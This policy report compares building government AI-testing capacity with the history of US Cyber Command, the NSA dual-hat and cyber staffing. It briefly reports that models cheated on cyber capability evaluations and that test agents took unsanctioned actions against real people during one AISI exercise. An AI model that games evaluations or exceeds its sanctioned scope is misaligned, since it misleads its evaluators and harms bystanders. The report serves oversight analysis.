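# Building state technical capacity for AI: lessons from Cyber Command and the Space Force

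## How armed forces raise specialists, and what testing AI requires

State technical capacity is a government's ability to understand, test and direct a technology with people and tools it controls. Frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, strain that ability because a government has to judge whether a new model is safe to release or fit for some military use, but the people who know the model best work for the company that sells it. When Britain set up a testing institute in 2023, the UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments needed their own technical expertise in such a new and fast-moving field. Armed forces have faced similar shortages. The United States built Cyber Command for operations in computer networks and the Space Force for satellites and launch, and both needed specialists whom industry also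 wanted.

In June 2026 the US government had to make decisions about AI releases before it had settled how to make them. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as "covered", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The order contained no mechanism for stopping a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's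 request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. These dates come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration. "Licensing" is the think tank's word for what the White House calls voluntary.

The government could act on a model, but outsiders could not see or check the technical judgement behind the action. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that officials finished the testing framework in August and that the White House had not published it as of 10 September.

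### What an evaluation body needs

An evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI models and reports on their capabilities, risks and safeguards. It needs skilled people, access to the models, computing power in secure facilities, and enough authority for its findings to influence decisions.

Testing AI first requires skilled people, because someone has to interpret the results. In July 2026 the British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone has to read the record of what a model did and decide whether it really passed. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, counts the ability to tell a robust finding from an artefact of the test among the scarcest skills in the field, too scarce for each police force to have its own experts. Evaluators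 also need subject specialists, since a software engineer cannot judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. The American testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST does not employ all of the experts this work requires, and by May 2026 a taskforce it convenes had drawn in participants from more than ten agencies.

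*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is unrestricted, so the tester can also retrain the model and see what it does then. A tester with no access before release has to use the commercial product. Its safety filters can hide what the model is able to do, and its usage limits may allow too few runs for sound statistics. The likely error is then a false negative, in which the tester misses a dangerous ability.

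Time is often the tightest limit on testing. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments in their survey took more than 20 working days. In a short window, testers mostly run the tests they already have and don't have time to design new ones for odd behavior they notice along the way.

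Companies have a reason to limit outside testers' access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk that outside testing creates, including theft of the model and log-in rights that remain active after the job ends. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper. Google supported the work and, as an AI developer, has an interest in the subject. The risks are still real, and they make a tester's own security a condition of access.

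The computing power available for a test affects its result as well as its speed. AISI found in July 2026 that raising the limit on how much computation an AI agent may use on a task changed its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier appeared to move. (An agent is a model set up to act through software tools over many steps.) An evaluator on a small budget may therefore report that a model cannot do something a well-funded attacker could get it to do.

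Test facilities must prevent AI models from causing harm outside them. In one 2026 exercise, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising attacks. It left internet access on because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which it may do as a trusted testing partner. The agents then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and in October described changes to the security of its test environment. The test's realism made it both informative and dangerous, and no evaluator can entirely remove that trade-off by spending more.

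Money helps least with the need for authority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that in Britain, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public if a company declines to hand over a model before release. A bill to make evaluation mandatory had not passed by early 2026. CAISSI also works through voluntary agreements. The American order gives more authority to the NSA, whose director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no outsider could then catch a mistake. Liu proposes placing federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and technical staff, between the companies and the agencies. This would take more time but add a check on the measurements, and the NSA director would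 still make the decision.

These needs depend on one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 exercise in which several national institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record shows no Kenyan staff running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test without controlling the computing, money and model access behind it never reached more than partial independence. Twelve projects is a small sample, but well-funded institutes can be dependent too, because whoever supplies a resource at its own discretion can withdraw it. AISI has ample staff and money, yet it gets its early look at models from the companies it assesses.

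### Raising forces and using them

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) separates force generation, which is recruiting, training and equipping forces, from force employment, which is commanding them in operations. A company would give both jobs to one manager.

A military service, such as the Army or the Space Force, raises forces and has its own budget, schools, ranks and promotion boards. A combatant command uses those forces in operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) defines a combatant command as one with a broad, continuing mission under a single commander, with major components from two or more military departments. Of the eleven combatant commands, seven cover regions (one of them space) and four cover functions such as transport and cyber operations. By law, the chain of command runs from the President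 to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commander, unless the President directs otherwise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the service chiefs advise and sit on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which has no authority to command combatant forces.

In space, the Space Force raises specialists and a separate headquarters, Space Command, uses them. Cyber has no service of its own, so Cyber Command relies on the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps for its people.

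The Secretary of Defense can create a defence agency when several military departments need the same supply or service and a single provider would be more effective or economical. There are 20 of these agencies, with large civilian workforces. One is the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. A programme office is a much smaller team of engineers, contract specialists and budget staff, under one manager, responsible for getting a particular system designed, bought, tested and delivered. That work is part of acquisition, the process by which a defence ministry specifies, develops, buys and accepts equipment and software.

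To see how the parts fit together, suppose 45 soldiers form a Cyber Protection Team, which looks for intruders on the military's own networks. That size is realistic. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) reports that the Cyber Mission Force, the pool of teams that the services supply to Cyber Command, had 133 teams and about 6,200 people when it reached full capacity in 2018, or roughly 47 people per team.

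The Army recruits the team's 45 members, pays them by rank on the same basic scale as soldiers who drive trucks, and decides on their promotions. It puts them through basic training and its own cyber courses, then supplies the team to Cyber Command through its component headquarters, Army Cyber Command. The Army issues their everyday equipment, while a programme office, quite possibly in another service, buys the software they use to hunt for intruders. Once the team is at work, Cyber Command decides which network it searches and what it does about an intruder, but the Army still controls the soldiers' careers. The Department of War concedes in its public summary of CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan to reform this arrangement, that under the older system an operator might spend three years in a critical post and then have to move to an unrelated job.

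Under the plan, Cyber Command would screen the Army's candidates and set a standard incentive payment for each role, according to slides from U.S. Cyber Command, and a training centre under its lead would provide advanced courses. The Army would continue to recruit and would supply the tactical headquarters that supports the team. Cyber Command has the greatest need for these specialists, but even after the reform it would depend on the Army, which must also recruit infantry, to produce them.

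The commander of Cyber Command is also director of the NSA, an arrangement known as dual-hatting. This gives the younger Cyber Command a close link to the NSA's staff and equipment, but it also leaves one person to settle any conflict between the two organisations. Congress has questioned the arrangement since the command began in 2010.

### Secrets, and fitness for a stated use

Each of the 45 soldiers needs a security clearance to work on a classified network. A clearance is the government's formal decision, after checking a person's history, finances and foreign ties, to trust that person with secrets up to a certain level. Clearances also limit who can test AI. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but the benchmark under the June order is classified, so only cleared people can work on it. Most staff at AI companies hold no clearance, a problem raised in a commentary in *Trump Signs Executive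 Order For AI Testing*, on the forum LessWrong. The engineers who built a model may therefore be unable to read the standard that the government applies to it.

Military AI assurance is the testing and evidence that justify trusting an AI system in a stated military use. Hurel and colleagues distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is that network together with its interface, data, filters and setting. The stated use matters because one model can be part of many systems with quite different risks. A model that is safe enough for public release might still be useless, or even harmful, when used to sort intercepted messages in a language it handles badly.

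Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to test AI used in classified work. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) suggests more expertise inside government and invented scenarios for stress-testing systems without access to classified data. These scenarios would help, but someone with a clearance would still have to confirm that they resemble the real work.

A defence ministry has one advantage in testing AI because, as the buyer, it can refuse a system that fails. When a company releases a model to the public, the government is not the buyer and needs some other power to object. In June 2026 Washington used export controls, which Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted by The Irish Times, called "very poorly suited" to the purpose, since they also cut off allied governments that could have used the models for cyber defence. The buyer's role may grow. In May the White House's cyber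 office was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### Why compare AI testing with cyber and space

Cyber and space are natural comparisons for AI because the state started from a similar position in each. Both were new areas of military organisation. The Pentagon declared cyberspace an operational domain only in 2009, and the Space Force dates from 2019. Skilled people were scarce, and private industry could compete for them. The Department of War names "lucrative private-sector opportunities" among its difficulties in keeping experienced cyber operators, and rocket and satellite companies want many of the same engineers as the Space Force. AI companies also attract the people who could staff an evaluation body, probably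 even more strongly.

The older cases also give some idea of how long such an organisation takes to settle. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, compares both the early Cyber Command and the Space Force to start-ups inside government. In FDD's *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026), he is willing to forgive the first three to six years of trouble in raising cyber forces, but is much less forgiving of the years since. AISI turned three in November 2026, which puts it at about the lower end of that rough range.

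The comparison has one large limit. Cyber Command and the Space Force exist to conduct or support military operations, with forces and equipment under government control. AI evaluators only judge products that belong to private companies, and somebody else has to act on their findings.

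## Cyber Command and the NSA under one commander

When Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command on 23 June 2009, two military organisations were already doing parts of its job. One defended the Pentagon's networks and the other ran offensive operations. Both belonged to Strategic Command, the combatant command in charge of nuclear forces. *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that in 2008 an infected flash drive was inserted into a military laptop in the Middle East, and that the code on it spread through classified and unclassified networks and opened a route for sending data to foreign-controlled servers.

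The new command absorbed both organisations, stayed under Strategic Command and began operations in 2010. President Obama put the director of the NSA in charge of it, as Gates had recommended.

Congress raised the command's rank in December 2016. The law, now the section of the U.S. Code titled *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, required the President to set up a full combatant command under a four-star officer. President Trump ordered the change in August 2017. It took effect in 2018, twenty years after the Pentagon's first joint task force for the field, by the chronology in the Heritage Foundation's *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?*

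Many of the commander's duties under that law, such as writing doctrine, running specialist courses and proposing budgets, resemble those of a service chief. Another duty is "formulating and submitting requirements for intelligence support", which means asking intelligence agencies for the information the command needs. The most important of those agencies is the NSA, which the commander also runs.

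### What the NSA lent

At first the NSA lent Cyber Command personnel, equipment and resources, according to the Congressional Research Service. Pentagon officials told GAO that it also lent buildings, computing infrastructure, testing facilities and the means to develop new tools. Both organisations work at Fort Meade, an Army base in Maryland. The Pentagon began to build the Cyber Mission Force only in 2012, so for about two years the command had none of the teams that now carry out its missions.

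Access to foreign networks was probably the most valuable thing the NSA lent Cyber Command. To disrupt a network, an attacker has to get in and stay unnoticed long enough to learn how it works. Spying requires the same things, and the NSA already had footholds in foreign networks and tools for getting more. NSA officials told GAO that they shared tools and tactics with several government agencies but that Cyber Command depended on them particularly heavily.

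The NSA takes a risk each time it lends Cyber Command a tool. A spying tool works only until someone notices it, and victims tend to notice an attack. Their engineers may then recover the tool and look for it elsewhere, and the NSA could lose sources in places unrelated to the operation.

The NSA used its own resources to acquire capabilities for Cyber Command. An agreement between the agency and Strategic Command itemised the costs of setting up and running the new headquarters, but officials told GAO that staff did not always understand how the NSA and Cyber Command divided their resources.

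### How one officer decides

Many senior American officers hold two posts. The head of European Command, for example, is also NATO's supreme commander in Europe. Before 2010, the NSA's director was already chief of the Central Security Service, which links the agency to the military services' own codebreaking units. Pairing the NSA with Cyber Command was more awkward because Cyber Command conducts military operations, while the NSA collects intelligence for customers outside the armed forces as well.

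To see what the shared commander changes, suppose the NSA has been reading the email of a foreign air-defence headquarters for two years. War is close, and Cyber Command's planners want to use that access to wipe the headquarters' servers an hour before an air strike. NSA analysts object that the email would show, after the strike, what the enemy had lost and what it planned to do next. Wiping the servers would cut off this intelligence, and it might also reveal to the enemy's engineers a technique that the NSA uses on a dozen other networks.

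If each organisation had its own leader, the NSA's director could take the objection to the Secretary of Defense and to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Cyber Command's commander would argue the other side to the Secretary. Staff in both organisations would write papers and look for a compromise, though the air strike might be only days away.

A single leader hears from both teams and can approve the attack, refuse it or ask for a compromise, such as a brief disruption by another route. Officials from several Pentagon bodies told GAO that this sped up decisions because disputes no longer had to go up two chains of command.

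If the two jobs were separate, the commander might expose a source that someone else had spent years building, or the NSA director might protect the source too carefully while pilots took the risk. A single leader is responsible for both the intelligence and the operation, and so also has reason to weigh the two losses against each other. The drawback is that the President and the Secretary may not learn of a disagreement settled at Fort Meade, and so may not get the chance to overrule the decision.

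### The arguments for and against

Officers who have held the job tend to defend the arrangement, mostly for its speed. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of both organisations, told senators in April 2025 that it let him move with "speed and agility and unity of effort", according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan*. His successor credited it with decisions "at the speed of war and speed of relevance" in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that it had helped both organisations fulfil their missions "better than each could do alone".

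Caine's point supports cooperation between the NSA and Cyber Command, which opponents of the dual-hat also want. When Obama called in December 2016 for separate leaders "able to devote themselves to each organization's respective mission", he expected the two organizations to keep sharing what they had built together. The two sides disagree about whether the NSA would keep lending resources to Cyber Command once the NSA director no longer commanded it.

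In 2013, Obama was close to ending the arrangement under which General Keith Alexander led both Cyber Command and the NSA. Alexander and other senior officials persuaded him to wait, arguing that only a shared leader could ensure that the NSA did not withhold resources from Cyber Command, according to a Washington Post account quoted by Security Affairs. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping one leader, and the NSA's own director was among those making it. The alternative would be written agreements on who lends what and when. Officials told GAO that the two bodies would need such agreements after a split because many of their joint procedures depended on the shared leadership.

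A recent example of close cooperation is the January 2026 operation in Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Rudd praised Cyber Command's staff for integrating cyber effects and intelligence with the mission. The operation took place under a single acting leader, so it is some evidence that the arrangement works, though two leaders with good agreements might have done as well.

Critics' first objection is to the workload of a single commander. In 2017 officials from both organisations agreed that, as Cyber Command matured and its operations multiplied, one person could face an "overwhelming" range of issues. Its operations have since multiplied. According to Rudd's statement, American teams carried out more than two dozen missions in 2025 alone to hunt for intruders on other countries' networks. The command also supports campaigns against Iran and drug cartels.

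There are also conflicting complaints of favouritism. Cyber Command officials told GAO they had heard that other combatant commands, which also depend on the NSA, feared that Cyber Command's requests would get priority. The Record reported that some people in the intelligence world believe Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources. But experts cited in Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split* (2025) described a split as a way to "de-shackle" Cyber Command. Complaints from both sides don't show that the commander judges trade-offs fairly, since an erratic judge would probably draw them too. The decisions are secret, so outsiders cannot count how often each side wins.

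Another objection is that having one leader for both organizations limits who can hold the job. Cyber Command's leader must by law be a general or admiral, so the NSA cannot have a civilian director under this arrangement. Some intelligence officials are uncomfortable with a uniformed officer running the world's largest spy agency. The President must also find one person fit for two demanding posts.

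GAO's list of pros and cons is the fullest public one, but, as Lawfare's *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* pointed out, it conveys only the Defense Department's view. GAO sent questionnaires to 25 of the department's components, and 14 answered the questions on the dual-hat in full. None of the four military services, which supply Cyber Command's people, was among the 14. The list also leaves out the view of the Director of National Intelligence, who is outside the department. James Clapper, who held that post in 2016, had supported separate leaders, as had the defence secretary, Ashton Carter.

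### The conditions for a split

The 2016 act that gave Cyber Command more independence from Strategic Command also made it harder to separate from the NSA. Section 1642 bars ending the dual-hat arrangement until the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly certify that doing so would not create unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. The department must also assess whether each organisation could do its work independently. According to Lisbeth Perez's summary of the conditions in the trade publication MeriTalk, Cyber Command would need its own command systems and the tools and capabilities to operate separately.

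Obama signed the act but objected to what he called "unnecessary and bureaucratic administrative burdens" on ending the arrangement, according to ExecutiveGov. He left office within weeks. In the last months of Trump's first term, officials drew up another plan for a split, and some members of Congress immediately attacked it.

Under President Biden, an outside review in 2022 favoured keeping the arrangement. General Paul Nakasone, who was running both organisations at the time and so had a stake in the answer, said the review found "substantial benefits that present compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". Congress was still unsure, and in December 2022 it ordered the Pentagon to study how Cyber Command gets its people, including whether and how having a single leader helps each organisation.

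Trump's advisers revived the idea of a split before his second term. In 2025 Representatives Don Bacon, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, promised to fight it, and Bacon said the armed services committees of both chambers were strongly opposed. By about September the administration had quietly dropped the plan. Anonymous officials told The Record that senior administration officials believed it would take up to three years to dissolve the arrangement and another three to put the two organisations fully back together. On that timetable, the work would have run to about 2031, well past the end of Trump's term.

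Congress then added another barrier to a split. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 bars the Pentagon from spending money to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The wording does not rule out a split, but according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*, it effectively preserves the dual-hat.

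### One dismissal, two vacancies

The arrangement had already been tested in April 2025, when Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who had succeeded Nakasone in both posts. Leaders of the two organisations normally stay on when the presidency changes hands, and Nakasone had served for six years. The far-right activist Laura Loomer claimed credit for the firing. The White House also dismissed Wendy Noble, Haugh's civilian deputy at the NSA, according to HSToday's *Army Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd Nominated to Lead National Security Agency*.

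The NSA had lost its two most senior leaders and Cyber Command its commander. Hartman, Cyber Command's deputy since January 2024, became acting head of both organisations. The NSA therefore spent most of the next year under an officer whose previous job had been at Cyber Command.

The dual-hat arrangement also complicated the search for a successor. The White House planned to appoint a new NSA deputy, then review the arrangement, and only then nominate either one officer for both posts or two separate leaders. Under that plan, neither organisation could get a permanent chief until officials decided whether the two should share one. The administration named Joseph Francescon as NSA deputy in August 2025 and dropped the review soon afterwards. The Record then described Hartman as the likely choice for the permanent job, but in December Trump nominated Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd instead.

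Rudd came from special operations and was deputy commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. He had no direct experience in cyberspace. At the January hearing he said he saw benefits in the dual-hat but promised to "assess continuously" whether it was the best way to lead the two organisations, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026). The Senate confirmed him by 71 votes to 29 on 10 March 2026, during a war with Iran. By then the two organisations had been without a permanent leader for eleven months.

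During the vacancy, Cyber Command kept hunting for intruders abroad and took part in the Venezuelan mission, so an experienced acting leader could evidently keep daily work going. The NSA fared less well. It lost nearly 2,000 staff between Trump's return to office and July 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). The vacancy cannot explain all of those departures. Trump returned more than two months before Haugh's dismissal, and by the time Haugh was dismissed the NSA was already planning to consolidate its offices, which many saw as a way to head off cuts from outside.

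Intelligence Online reported that Rudd, the new leader of both organizations, had concentrated on managing the NSA since taking over on 20 March. Cyber Command had its own reform plan to carry out, CYBERCOM 2.0, but it shared its commander with the NSA, which was in greater trouble.

In September 2026 Rudd still headed both Cyber Command and the NSA, and had just told the NSA's workforce that five "mission centers" would replace its directorates. The centers would cover China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported a 30-day timetable for the change and a January target for full operation. Officials told Matishak that Rudd and the deputy director, Tim Kosiba, knew the pace would "break things". One aim is to get intelligence to battlefields faster, a reasonable priority for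 a wartime commander, though some of the NSA's other customers may wonder how it will affect them.

In September, it was unclear how the overhaul would change the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command. If the agency breaks things during the overhaul, Cyber Command may use some of them, and it has no separate chief who could object. Nakasone thinks the overhaul is "probably needed" but thinks its success depends on execution and on a workforce under growing retirement pressure (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

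### Starting inside an older body

Borrowing from the NSA suited Cyber Command because it needed to start quickly. It was operating within about a year of Gates's order, with experienced people and working tools. Recruiting its own codebreakers and finding its own ways into foreign networks would have taken much longer.

The arrangement was supposed to be temporary but had no end date, which caused trouble later. In 2016, Congress made a split conditional on Cyber Command's ability to operate without the NSA, but a command that can borrow the NSA's tools has little reason to spend scarce money on duplicating them. In late 2022, twelve years after the command opened, Congress was still asking the Pentagon which of the two organizations' capabilities should be joint and which only compatible. Each year of sharing also adds procedures and systems that officials would have to separate in a split.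 A split in 2013 might have taken less than the six years that later officials feared, though this can't be verified now.

Cyber Command has become less dependent on the NSA in some respects. It now controls a budget of nearly $4 billion, according to Rudd's statement, and sets training standards for cyber forces. Tools and access are harder to share, because Cyber Command can damage them by using them. Sharing a building or payroll office causes much less friction. A state that starts a technical body inside an older one could share offices for as long as it likes, but it would do well to set a date and a budget at the start for replacing whatever the host cannot safely lend.

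American lawmakers still like the idea of one person leading two organizations. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would put one official in charge of two conflicting Pentagon functions, information technology and cyber policy, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. The committee voted 14 to 13 against creating a separate cyber service, which would reopen the question of who should lead the NSA.

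AI has added to Rudd's job. He now decides which AI models count as "covered" under the June 2026 order, and he also commands the forces that would most like to use them. If a model turned out to be very good at breaking into networks, he would have to judge it both as a danger to the public and as a possible weapon. The dual-hatted leader already faces a similar choice between keeping an intelligence source and using it for an attack.

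## Recruiting, training, paying and keeping cyber operators

Cyber Command borrowed tools and buildings from the NSA, but the military services supply its teams, which combine operators, analysts, linguists and programmers. Cyber Command considers three of these jobs critical. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) focuses on one of them, the Interactive On-Net Operator (ION), because the training is so long and costly. An ION works live inside an adversary's network, where a careless command may alert the defenders.

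### From recruit to operator

A computer science graduate who joins the Air Force as an officer, and will eventually become an ION, may find that the recruiting system takes little interest in the degree. Mark Montgomery complained on FDD's media call that the services test recruits on push-ups, sit-ups and a timed run, and don't ask whether they can write Python. When a service does look for technical talent, it is often for other work. The Navy, in which Montgomery served for 32 years, steers its best test scorers towards nuclear power. In January 2026 the Pentagon planned to start with a pilot that tests people already in uniform for cyber aptitude, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing transcript *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan* (2026).

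The work is classified, so the officer also needs a clearance. Officials from across the Pentagon told GAO auditors that slow clearances kept teams below strength (*DOD Training*, 2019). Marine Corps officials later gave the same reason for some of their empty cyber posts.

Officers take a general cyber course of six to nine months right after commissioning, then train for the ION role. ION training takes from one year to nearly three, including certification. The services put its cost at between $220,000 and $500,000 per person, a range that GAO could not check independently. An Air Force officer who goes directly from the first course to the second spends about three years in training. Some of that time is probably spent waiting, since Army officials described long breaks between the ION courses and delays before candidates could start them.

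Certification qualifies the officer individually, but the team must also train together and pass an evaluation, which Cyber Command calls collective training. This comes after basic training and the foundational courses for each job. An intelligence analyst takes 14 of these courses. Further training then keeps the team's skills current.

The Air Force requires three more years of active duty from anyone who completes ION training, so an officer's first tour as a qualified operator lasts about three years. By the end of that tour, the officer has served for about six years and worked as a qualified operator for roughly half of them.

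At that point the officer can leave. Companies want these skills, and so does the NSA, which Montgomery says "picks off the top people". Scott Stalker, then the senior enlisted leader of Cyber Command and the NSA, estimated that it took 18 months to identify, clear and fully train a replacement, according to PubK Group. This is half the Air Force officer's three years, probably because the estimate also covers easier jobs. Stalker also described how the military spends hundreds of thousands of dollars training someone who then joins a company the military hires as a contractor.

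### How time in post affects recruitment

A simple model shows how much a longer stay is worth. Suppose a command needs *N* people doing productive work at any one time. Each person stays for *T* years in total and spends the first *t* of those years on clearance and training, which leaves *T* − *t* years of work. If the command takes in *r* people a year and its size is steady, it has *r* × (*T* − *t*) productive people at any moment. That has to equal *N*, so:

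yearly intake = *N* / (*T* − *t*)

The payroll also includes the trainees. Total staff is the yearly intake multiplied by the number of years each person stays:

total staff = *N* × *T* / (*T* − *t*)

The productive share, meaning the fraction of a person's time in post that remains after training and clearance, is (*T* − *t*) / *T*.

Suppose a command has 100 productive posts to fill and training takes 1.5 years, which matches Stalker's estimate. If people stay for three years, including training, the command needs 200 staff and about 67 recruits a year. If they stay for six, it needs 133 staff and about 22 recruits a year, a two-thirds cut in recruitment.

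Cutting training from 1.5 years to one also helps. If people still stay for three years, the command needs 150 staff instead of 200. To get the same reduction through retention alone, it would have to persuade people to stay another year and a half.

Under the services' rules in 2022, *T* − *t* varied widely. The table shows how much longer a newly certified ION had to serve, as reported or estimated by GAO, and the yearly intake needed to keep 100 posts filled if everyone left as soon as they could. Many people stay longer, so the intake figures are worst cases.

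| Service | Time owed after ION training | Yearly intake for 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and Air Force | 3 years | 33 |
| Army, enlisted | about 2.4 years | 41 |
| Army, officers | about 1.9 years | 53 |
| Marine Corps | about 13 months left on the first contract | 92 |

The Army's regulation set an officer's service obligation at three times the length of the training. GAO estimated the obligation for the ION course at 687 days, which implies about 229 days of classes. But the course did not appear in the Army's training records, so career counsellors lacked the information to work out how long anyone had to serve. Army Cyber Command officials said that officers had sometimes taken a year-long course costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and left the military soon after certification.

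The model is rough. It assumes that everyone finishes training. If a quarter of recruits failed, the command would need to recruit a third more people. It also treats all qualified people as equally good. Montgomery used to say that the cyber force had too few people, until someone from the NSA explained that its headcount was closer to target than that implied. The real shortage was of "masters", the highest of three skill levels. If mastery took four years and everyone left after three, a command would have no masters however many people it recruited. The same problem could affect any organisation where training is long and people leave soon, including AI evaluators.

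### Why "fully operational" teams were not ready

The Pentagon planned the Cyber Mission Force's 133 teams in 2012 and began forming them in 2013. The Army supplied 41 teams, the Navy 40, the Air Force 39 and the Marine Corps 13, according to FDD's *United States Cyber Force* (2024). About half of the teams protect the military's own networks. The others conduct operations for combatant commands, defend the country against serious attacks, or support the teams that do either.

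In May 2018 Cyber Command announced that all 133 teams had reached full operational capability, ahead of its October deadline. Pentagon officials defined the term to mean that a team had been evaluated as able to perform its mission as designed, and a team could keep that status even if its best people left soon afterward.

Suppose two teams each need five experienced operators, but their service has only five in all. The first team passes its evaluation in March. The five operators then move to the second team, which passes in June. The service can now report two fully operational teams, although only one could do its job.

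GAO found that by November 2018 many of the 133 teams no longer had all the trained people they needed and fell below Cyber Command's readiness standards. Between August 2017 and November 2018, its auditors examined training standards and quarterly readiness reports, and interviewed officials from Cyber Command, the services and some of the teams. Officials said that the services had moved people between teams and that a high pace of operations left little time for training. GAO also blamed Cyber Command's senior leaders for giving the milestone a higher priority than readiness. GAO removed the readiness levels from the unclassified version of its report, so the public cannot tell how many teams fell below the standards.

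FDD interviewed more than 75 serving and retired officers, who gave a harsher account. Several said that Cyber Command had moved a limited number of effective people from team to team so that each team looked complete when its turn came. The interviews call for some caution because FDD withheld the officers' names and used their accounts to argue for a separate cyber service. But GAO, which was not promoting such a proposal, had reported the same movement of people five years earlier.

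Cyber Command responded by giving each member of the force a unique identifier to track who moved where. It also issued new reporting rules that put readiness ahead of milestones. Teams must recertify every two years, or sooner if half of their members leave. GAO saw improvement in the quarterly reports and made no recommendation on readiness. Its eight recommendations dealt with training plans, course standards and independent assessors. GAO has closed all eight as implemented, mostly based on documents the Pentagon had produced by April 2022. Those documents were necessary, but they are weak evidence that the teams became better at their jobs.

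The 2022 audit found that staffing figures could also hide a shortage. GAO collected data for 2017 to 2021 on the career fields that officials identified as mainly cyber, and counted a field as short if the service had filled fewer than 80 per cent of its authorised posts. Most fields in the Army, Navy and Air Force met that threshold, but four of the Marine Corps' six fell below it in 2021, including the field for enlisted defensive operators, which was only 56 per cent full.

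Cyber Command assigns people by work role, the specific job they do on a team, and only the Navy tracked its staff that way. The Army's main enlisted cyber field was 98 per cent full in 2021, but its soldiers filled eight work roles, and Cyber Command officials told GAO that three of these, all high-value, were critically understaffed. By April 2025 the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps had also found ways to track work roles, according to GAO's follow-up.

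The Pentagon authorised up to 14 more teams in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service reports, and planned to form them by 2026. The Navy was due to supply four. According to FDD, it was clear by mid-2023 that the Navy could not do so for at least a few years, because it first had to improve the readiness of the people it already had.

### Obligations, bonuses and other remedies

The simplest way to keep people longer is to require it. The Marine Corps introduced a service obligation for ION training in January 2023. The Army did the same for officers that August and later issued an interim rule for enlisted soldiers. If the obligation is three years, the worst case in the table falls to 33 recruits a year. But an obligation can deter volunteers. Army officials told GAO that two other cyber fields attracted few applicants, partly because the training added 36 months of service. GAO closed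 its recommendations once the new rules existed, without figures on how many more operators stayed.

Bonuses have cost a lot, and their effect is uncertain. GAO put the services' spending on cyber retention bonuses at $160 million or more a year from 2017 to 2021, although the sums it itemises for 2021 come to well under half of that. The Army paid $2.9 million to 100 cyber operations specialists in 2017 and $3.5 million to 72 in 2021, so the average bonus rose from $29,000 to about $49,000. More people might have left without the bonuses, but officials in all of the services said they still had trouble keeping qualified people.

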